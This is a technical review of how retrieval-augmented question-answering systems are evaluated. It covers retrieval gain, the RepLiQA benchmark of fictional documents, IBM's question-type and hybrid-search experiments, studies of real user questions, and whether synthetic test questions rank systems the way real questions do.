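Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured the change question by question. They scored how closely an answer matches the reference, with and without retrieval, and defined the gain as the logarithm of the ratio:

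gain = log( (quality with retrieval + ε) / (quality without retrieval + ε) )

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The gain is 0.69 if the quality doubles and −0.69 if it halves. They tested Falcon3, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 3,600 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. The average gain was positive on all three, but the gains clustered around zero, and on HotpotQA more than 30% of the questions had a negative gain. The quality score can also fall when the wording changes, so a negative gain doesn't always mean that retrieval turned a right answer into a wrong one.

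These results suggest that a system should search only when it needs to. According to Tang and colleagues, models judge their own knowledge poorly, so asking them whether to search is unreliable. Dado and colleagues found that features of the question alone could not predict the gain from retrieval at all. The best predictor also used the passages and the model's answers. A system that used such predictions to decide when to retrieve gave better answers than one that always retrieved.

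### RepLiQA: documents about things that don't exist

A more radical solution is to ask about facts that no model can have learned. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) had a contractor hire 80 to 90 writers to produce documents of about 1,000 words each, with fictional people and events, on 17 topics such as company policies, local news and cybersecurity. One document reports a ransomware attack on "Greenfield University".

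Other workers then wrote five questions per document after reading only an automatic summary of it, so about 20% of the questions have no answer in the document. Further workers wrote the answers from the full text. The dataset has 17,954 documents and 89,770 questions.

The researchers tested 18 models on the first part of RepLiQA and compared the results with TriviaQA. The main measure was recall, here the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer. For some models, they also left out the documents:

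| Model | TriviaQA, with document | TriviaQA, without | RepLiQA, with document | RepLiQA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.8 | 93.0 | 60.9 | 8.6 |
| Mistral Large | 86.8 | 88.1 | 72.3 | 26.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 16.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.0 | 82.9 | 59.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 61.0 | 54.8 | 19.4 |

On TriviaQA, most of these models scored about the same with and without the document, and GPT-4o scored higher without it. TriviaQA scores therefore provide almost no evidence of how well these models read. On RepLiQA, the models needed the document.

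Monteiro and colleagues interpret the gap of 14 to 31 points between the two datasets as a sign that models rely more on memory than on reading. Differences in the answers are another possible explanation. TriviaQA's answers are mostly names, while RepLiQA's are often phrases or whole sentences, which are harder to match word for word. Recall also favours long answers. WizardLM 2 7B had higher recall on RepLiQA than GPT-4o (65.8 against 60.9) but a much lower F1 (24.5 against 61.9). The comparison of scores with and without the document, on the same questions, is better evidence that models rely on memory.

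Models score above zero without a document, partly because a long guess shares some words with the reference answer and partly because they can answer some questions from general knowledge. One question asks what the banshee is an omen of in countryside folklore, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered death.

### Are invented facts a fair test?

One objection to testing models on documents about a fictional university is that real documents are different. A company's files mention real customers, laws and products, and a model's general knowledge helps it make sense of them. Gu and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they gave their best model the right passage for SQuAD questions, it correctly answered 78% of those whose answers were in its pretraining text and 74% of the rest. Real documents can also contradict what a model learned in training, for example after a law has changed, and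 questions about a fictional university don't test that.

In an article for ServiceNow, the software company that made the dataset, Monteiro and colleagues point out that any model can correctly answer who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but a company's parental leave policy is as new to the model as a fictional one. Invented documents seem a fair substitute for private documents like that policy, but a weaker one for documents that update or dispute public facts.

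Monteiro and colleagues found about 130 documents with unfilled placeholders such as "[Your Company]", and 25 that end with a note that the conclusion was left out at the user's request. The notes look like language model output, although the instructions banned using one. A tiny fraction of the documents have these flaws, but the flaws cast doubt on how many of the rest people wrote themselves.

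Invented facts also stop being new once they are public. The researchers released the dataset in five parts between June 2024 and June 2025 and recommended using the latest. They also proposed subtracting a model's score on the latest part from its score on the first, since a model trained on the first part should do better on it. All five parts have been public for about a year and a half, so neither safeguard works for a model trained on recent web text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched web corpora for benchmark items and found that new benchmarks gradually turn up in recent corpora.

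### Reporting the closed-book score as well

Most teams can't write thousands of fictional documents, but with one extra run they can test the same questions without retrieval and report both scores. Ideally, they would also report how many wrong answers retrieval corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong, because the two scores show only the difference between those counts.

Scores with and without retrieval are comparable only if both runs use the same scoring rule and similar prompts. In BERGEN, retrieval raised the same model's score on the same questions by 14 points under one measure and 26 under another, so a reported gain means little unless the scoring rule is given. A model that readily says "I don't know" without documents will have a low closed-book score, which makes retrieval look more useful than it is.

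Outdated answer keys cause a different error. If a model remembers the old answer and retrieval corrects it, the comparison counts the correction as a spoiled answer. Some of the 4 spoiled answers in the example above could therefore be improvements.

When facts have changed, retrieval helps much more than a benchmark like NQ-open can show. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), search raised models' accuracy at checking claims about such facts by 27 to 42 points, depending on the model. Even with search, open models gave outdated answers to sports questions 20% of the time when they relied on the short extracts in the search results, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened. The 2% figure comes from only 48 answers.

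The comparison also can't show where a particular answer came from. In the example, 66 answers were right both times, and the model may have read some of them in the passages and remembered others. To find out, someone has to check whether the passages support each answer.

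## Tuning a retriever on public questions: IBM's experiment

People who build retrieval-augmented systems also use public benchmarks to choose settings. They try several versions of a retriever on Natural Questions or MS MARCO and run the best one on their own documents. This works only if the settings that suit public questions also suit their users' questions. Teixeira de Lima, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested part of that assumption at IBM Research in *Know Your RAG*. They argue that tuning on public data "can lead to non-optimal systems design", because public datasets may have a different mix of question types from the one a system will get.

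### Four types of question

The researchers sort questions by the kind of answer that the accompanying text, or context, provides:

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | The text states the answer, which is one piece of information | "What supply voltage should I use?", with a table of a sensor's properties |
| Summary | The text states the answer, which has several parts, so a shorter answer is still partly right | "Summarize their key findings for me", with a paper's conclusion |
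| Reasoning | The text doesn't state the answer, but a reader can work it out | "Has there been a net increase in consumption over 5 years?", with a report on a company's electricity use |
| Unanswerable | The text neither states nor implies the answer | "Is tomato a fruit or a vegetable?", with a patent on a coffee machine |

The type depends on the text as well as the question. The question about electricity would be a single-fact question if the report explicitly stated that consumption had risen.

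The researchers had Meta's Llama-3-70b label about 35,600 questions from six public datasets:

| Dataset | Single fact | Summary | Reasoning | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 68.9% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 15.6% |
| MS MARCO | 41.8% | 27.9% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 68.2% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 27.1% |
| NewsQA (news stories) | 83.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| HotpotQA | 42.9% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 53.4% |
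| PubMedQA (abstracts of medical papers) | 15.8% | 9.9% | 53.9% | 20.3% |

The study did not include Qasper. PubMedQA is the closest to it in subject, but its questions come with an abstract, whereas Qasper's question writers asked about things the abstract left out.

To check the labels, four people labelled the same 600 questions, 100 from each dataset, and the researchers took the majority label. Llama-3-70b agreed with the majority almost as well as a person did overall. It matched 92% of the single-fact labels but only 35% of the summary labels. It labelled another 48% of the summary questions as single facts, often because the parts of the answer were next to each other. For example, it labels "What devices use a USB cable?" as a single fact if one sentence lists all the devices.

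The true share of summary questions is therefore probably higher than the table shows. If the model made errors at the same rates on Natural Questions as on the checked sample, the share there would be about 24% instead of 9.9%. The same correction would leave MS MARCO with almost no single-fact questions, which can't be right for a dataset with so many queries like "barack obama age". The error rates must differ between datasets, so the table is only a rough guide to the mix of question types.

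The researchers kept only Natural Questions items with a marked long answer, so none of them should be unanswerable. Some of the 15.6% in the unanswerable column are probably the model's mistakes. Others are probably the original annotators' mistakes, since Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experts rejected 10% of the long answers they checked. Each HotpotQA question needs several texts, but the researchers supplied only one, so some of those questions may be unanswerable for that reason.

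### Balancing word search and vector search

The setting that the researchers tuned controls hybrid search, which combines word matching with embeddings. In its simplest form, the score of a text is:

score = (1 − w) × vector score + w × word score

Here w is the text weight. At 0 the system uses only embeddings, and at 1 it uses only words. A small change in w can change which text ranks first. Suppose text A has a vector score of 0.8 and a word score of 0.2, and text B has 0.7 and 0.9. With w = 0.1, A ranks first by 0.74 to 0.72. With w = 0.2, B ranks first by 0.74 to 0.68.

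The effect of a 0.1 weight on word matching depends on how the search software scales the scores, because BM25 scores have no upper limit while vector scores usually lie between 0 and 1. Word matching therefore doesn't necessarily contribute a tenth of the total score, and the best weight in one search engine may not be the best in another.

Teixeira de Lima and colleagues stored the texts in Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, with embeddings from a small public model. They tried weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and measured Recall@5, counting only the text that belonged to each question as correct. They did this for all the questions together and for each type except unanswerable:

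| Questions | Vectors only | Words only | Best recall | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, all | 75.2% | 71.9% | 80.4% | 0.10 |
| MS MARCO, single fact | 79.0% | 77.0% | 83.5% | 0.05 |
| MS MARCO, summary | 77.7% | 69.6% | 82.0% | 0.05 |
| MS MARCO, reasoning | 70.8% | 70.6% | 78.4% | 0.20 |
| Natural Questions, all | 68.6% | 46.4% | 68.6% | 0 |
| Natural Questions, single fact | 70.5% | 49.3% | 70.5% | 0 |
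| Natural Questions, summary | 71.9% | 43.6% | 71.9% | 0 |
| Natural Questions, reasoning | 69.0% | 43.4% | 69.0% | 0 |

On MS MARCO, a builder who tunes on all the questions would choose 0.10. But 0.05 would be better for a system whose users mostly ask for single facts, and 0.20 for one whose users mostly ask reasoning questions. On Natural Questions, question type makes no difference, because any word matching lowers recall for every type.

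### How far the results support the claim

The MS MARCO result shows that the best weight can depend on the type of question, but the loss in recall from choosing the wrong one is probably small. The paper gives recall only for the two extremes and the best setting, so the loss from using 0.10 on single-fact questions is unknown. Adding word search at the best weight, 0.05, gained 4.5 points on these questions, and 0.10 is the next setting up, so the loss is probably a fraction of that.

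The paper's other main example does not match its own results. Teixeira de Lima and colleagues say that PubMedQA questions as a whole do best with a weight of 0.05, while questions about single facts do best with vectors alone. But their table gives a recall of 93.5% at 0.05 and 94.9% with vectors alone. On those figures, the best weight for every type of PubMedQA question is 0, so one weight would suit them all.

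The best weights also move a lot when other parts of the system change. The researchers repeated the experiment with a second embedding model, and with a reranker added to each:

| System | MS MARCO: all | Single fact | Summary | Reasoning | Natural Questions: range across the four rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First embedding model | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| First model and reranker | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.10 |
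| Second embedding model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Second model and reranker | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 to 0.05 |

With a reranker, the best weight for reasoning questions on MS MARCO is 0 for one embedding model and 0.50 for the other. Part of this difference may be chance, because the reasoning group has only about 440 questions. Part may also come from errors in the tables, where several of the "best" recalls are lower than another figure in the same row. So the experiment gives no reliable rule such as "use more word matching for reasoning questions", and a weight tuned on one pipeline may be wrong for another.

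The paper's strongest evidence comes from comparing datasets. On NewsQA, vector search alone found the right story for 24.9% of the questions and word matching alone for 49.4%, and the best weight for combining them was 0.50. A builder who tuned on Natural Questions would have chosen a weight of 0, which uses vector search alone, and found half as many of the right stories as they could have.

Differences in text length and in whether the question writers had already seen the answer probably matter more here than the type of question. NewsQA's contexts are whole news stories, and small embedding models read only the first few hundred words of a text. Lee and colleagues had found that word search does better when the writers had already seen the answer, and IBM's results fit that pattern. Word search beats vectors on SQuAD 2.0 (83.1% against 77.6%) and loses badly on Natural Questions.

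The set-up for MS MARCO limits what its result means in practice. The researchers joined the ten passages that Bing had returned for each question into one long bundle, and a system had to find the bundle belonging to the question. Real systems search separate chunks that are not grouped by question. Other bundles may also contain the answer but count as wrong, as unmarked passages do in the ordinary MS MARCO search test.

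The experiment also tested only retrieval, without generating or scoring any answers. A gain of a few points in recall may matter little to the user. When Qu and colleagues improved recall on NQ-open by three points, exact match rose by only half a point.

### What people ask deployed assistants

The claim also depends on real users asking a different mix of questions than the public datasets contain. Recent studies of AI tools suggest that they do, although none uses IBM's four types.

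For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations over seven weeks in 2025. Visitors to a website asked a question, got replies from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and could vote for the better one. A language model sorted the questions by purpose, and its labels agreed closely with human labels (Cohen's κ of 0.81). Factual lookups made up 19.3% of the questions. The rest asked for things like explanations, recommendations, analysis or step-by-step guidance, and some had more than one purpose.

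The messages averaged 57.1 words. Even the factual lookups averaged 17.2, about twice the length of a question in Natural Questions. In 22.4% of the conversations the user wrote more than once, usually to clarify the question or follow up. Natural Questions, MS MARCO and Qasper treat each question as a single exchange, so they can't test whether a retriever can handle a follow-up such as "and what about the second one?".

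These visitors had come to test AI systems and may have asked more elaborate questions than usual. People also use AI for a broad range of tasks at work. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) classified 8.7 million messages that staff at 973 organisations had sent to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. The most common uses were writing, communication and synthesising information. Many of these tasks need no document search, so the study is better evidence of what employees want from an assistant than of what a retriever has to find.

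Company assistants also get questions that only private records can answer. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a pilot in which 55 employees sent an assistant about 4,000 questions in a month, on subjects including troubleshooting and internal policy. Tests for such assistants use questions like "What did I promise the support team in my last handoff email?", an example from *WinSyn* (2026). *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) names four common purposes for company searches: finding out about work and feedback, people, documents or code, and customers. The last two papers reflect test designers' views of what employees ask, not data on real use.

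The answers to such questions depend on who is asking and when, and may be spread over an email, a calendar and a project page. People rarely type questions like these into a public search engine, because they know it has no access to their inbox.

However, real questions aren't always longer or more complicated than search queries. To prepare for a chatbot, Kucia and Gawlik (*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, 2026) asked students at a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology what they had recently needed to know about their studies. The 322 questions from 89 students averaged 6.8 words, and some were as short as "Timetable?" or "Session end date?". Google's eight-word minimum would have excluded most of them from Natural Questions. People may put less effort into a survey than into a real request, so these questions may be unusually short.

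The students' questions were also highly repetitive. The class schedule accounted for 27% of them. Of the 165 that one fixed page or document could answer, a quarter needed the academic calendar. The other 157, or 49% of the total, had no such source because they needed live data or personal details or were too vague. No public benchmark in this group is as concentrated on a few pages, and a score averaged over a million different queries is weak evidence of how well a retriever finds the pages that matter most to these students.

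### Questions generated from a system's own documents

Real questions are scarce before a system is launched, so many builders have a language model write them. The model gets a passage from the system's own documents and writes a question and an answer. This is cheap, the questions are on the right subject, and nobody has to mark the correct passage because it is the one the model was given. However, the questions may all be alike.

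Teixeira de Lima and colleagues generated questions with a simple prompt from a guide by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and 95% of the questions were labelled as asking for a single fact. The prompt itself asks for a "factoid question" with a "specific, concise" answer, and the labeller also leans towards the single-fact category. The 95% figure therefore applies to this popular prompt, and a different one could give a different mix.

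Their own method starts with the answer:

1. The model writes a short theme for the passage, such as the city of Paris.
2. It extracts up to five factual statements, for example that Paris has about 2.1 million residents.
3. It merges the statements into three summaries, and draws three conclusions that the passage doesn't state, such as that Paris is an important economic centre in the European Union.
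4. It picks one statement, summary or conclusion at random and writes a question that only this answers. The conclusion about Paris becomes "What is the role of Paris in the EU?"

The theme helps with the problem Qasper's questions have in a large collection. With it, the model tends to generate "What is the population of Paris?" rather than "What's the city's population?"

The method produces a more varied set of questions, but often not the type requested. When the researchers asked for reasoning questions, the labeller classed 38% as reasoning and 24% as unanswerable. When they asked for summaries, it classed only 14% as summaries and 75% as single facts, though much of that may be due to the labeller's bias. They also trained a small model to imitate the method, which could write 2,000 questions in about 15 minutes on a laptop, but more of them were unanswerable. One model, Llama-3-70b,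 wrote the original questions, labelled them and graded their quality, so the results would not show errors it cannot recognise.

*Generating Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation in Enterprise Settings* (Filice, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes DataMorgana, a tool from the Technology Innovation Institute in Haifa that lets an administrator set the mix of questions. The administrator describes the expected kinds of question and user in ordinary language and gives each a probability. One group of categories might cover phrasing, with "Paris weather August" as a short search query and "I thought of visiting Paris this year, not sure when is the best time" as the start of a chatty one. Another might separate experts from beginners. For each question, the tool picks a random document and one category from every group, and puts the category descriptions into the prompt.

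DataMorgana's questions on Covid-19 research were closer to human ones than those from a fixed prompt. People asked questions such as "What is RANBP2?", and DataMorgana produced "When do RSV infections peak in children?". The fixed prompt produced longer questions, such as one about how the virus mainly spread at the start of the Wuhan outbreak and which of those routes mattered more.

On four document collections, DataMorgana's questions varied more in grammar and meaning than those from the researchers' own version of IBM's method, which used a fixed prompt. But fewer of DataMorgana's questions could be answered from their documents, 82–95% depending on the collection, compared with 96–100% for the fixed prompt. The same model that wrote the questions also judged whether they could be answered.

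A varied set of test questions can still be unrealistic. In DataMorgana, the administrator sets the mix of questions by guessing about future users, and Filice and colleagues did not test whether these questions lead to the same choice of system as real ones would.

The best-known question set made with DataMorgana is LiveRAG (Carmel, Filice and colleagues, *LiveRAG*, 2025). It has 895 questions from a 2025 contest in which teams built systems around the same language model and collection of web pages. The organisers used eight groups of categories, including answer type, politeness and number of spelling mistakes. The 137 questions that need two documents were harder for the competing systems than the 758 based on one.

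Carmel and colleagues point out that the questions reflect anticipated needs rather than actual ones, and that conclusions about real use need caution. The answer key also has a familiar weakness, since it comes from one or two documents and another page may have a better or conflicting answer. Writing new questions doesn't prevent a model from answering from memory either, and GPT-4.1 outscored some of the competing systems without any documents.

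Length shows how far both kinds of test set can be from real users:

| Questions | Average length |
|---|---|
| Students in Warsaw | 6.8 words |
| Natural Questions, sample measured by Carmel and colleagues | 9.0 words |
| LiveRAG | 15.3 words |
| Generated from the Warsaw faculty's documents | 15.7 words |
| Search Arena, factual lookups | 17.2 words |
| Search Arena, all messages | 57.1 words |

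### Do generated questions pick the same system as real ones?

An unrealistic test set can still be useful if it ranks systems correctly. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) checked this on four datasets. Two were the public datasets SQuAD and ASQA. The other two came from the software company Pegasystems and contained real questions that people had asked its internal assistants, with answers corrected by experts. For each dataset, GPT-4o generated 100 questions from the documents, and the researchers compared the system rankings from the generated and human questions.

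In the first experiment, the IBM researchers changed only how much text the retriever passed on: one chunk, five chunks, ten chunks, or ten with no minimum similarity. The two rankings mostly agreed. Kendall's τ averaged 0.67 with answers scored by ROUGE and 0.84 by BLEU. Four systems form only six pairs, so a τ of 0.67 means five of the six were in the same order. This is also an easy test, because ten chunks were usually better than one whatever the questions.

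In the second experiment, they kept the retriever fixed and compared up to five language models. Here the rankings often disagreed, and τ was negative for some datasets and measures. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o's questions and answers may favour systems that write like GPT-4o. The human test may also be biased, because the reference answers for the two company datasets began as an assistant's replies.

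Kucia and Gawlik tested the choice that IBM had studied, whether to add word search to embeddings. They had a Google tool, Gemini Notebook, generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's documents, and compared the results with those for the 165 student questions that had a source. The table shows how often the right source was among the first five results:

| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per question |
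|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors only, ChromaDB software | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Vectors only, Qdrant software | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Vectors and words, Qdrant software | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |
| *Always the five most requested pages* | 23.3% | 54.5% | |

On the generated questions, hybrid search scores almost five points higher than vector search in the same software. On the students' questions, the three retrievers are effectively tied. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking inverts, but 54.5% and 52.7% of 165 questions are 90 and 87, a difference of three questions. It is safer to conclude that a builder who trusted the generated questions would have accepted a slower system for no measurable gain.

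The likely reason is the same as for SQuAD, whose question writers also had the text in front of them. Long questions written that way give word search many words to match, unlike "Timetable?", which gives it almost none. Van Elburg and colleagues' more encouraging result doesn't contradict this, because they changed the amount of text retrieved and didn't test word search.

The last row of the table shows a problem with the students' questions too. A program that returns the same five pages for every question does as well as the best retriever, because so many students want the same pages. A test on real questions therefore needs a simple baseline like this one before anyone credits the retriever with the score.

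Kucia and Gawlik recommend using generated questions to check that a system can find information throughout its documents, and collecting 50–100 real questions before choosing a retriever. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a recall of 50% is about plus or minus ten points, which is too wide to choose between text weights of 0.05 and 0.10. But a sample of that size can show how long people's questions are, which pages they need most, and roughly how many of their questions the documents can't answer.
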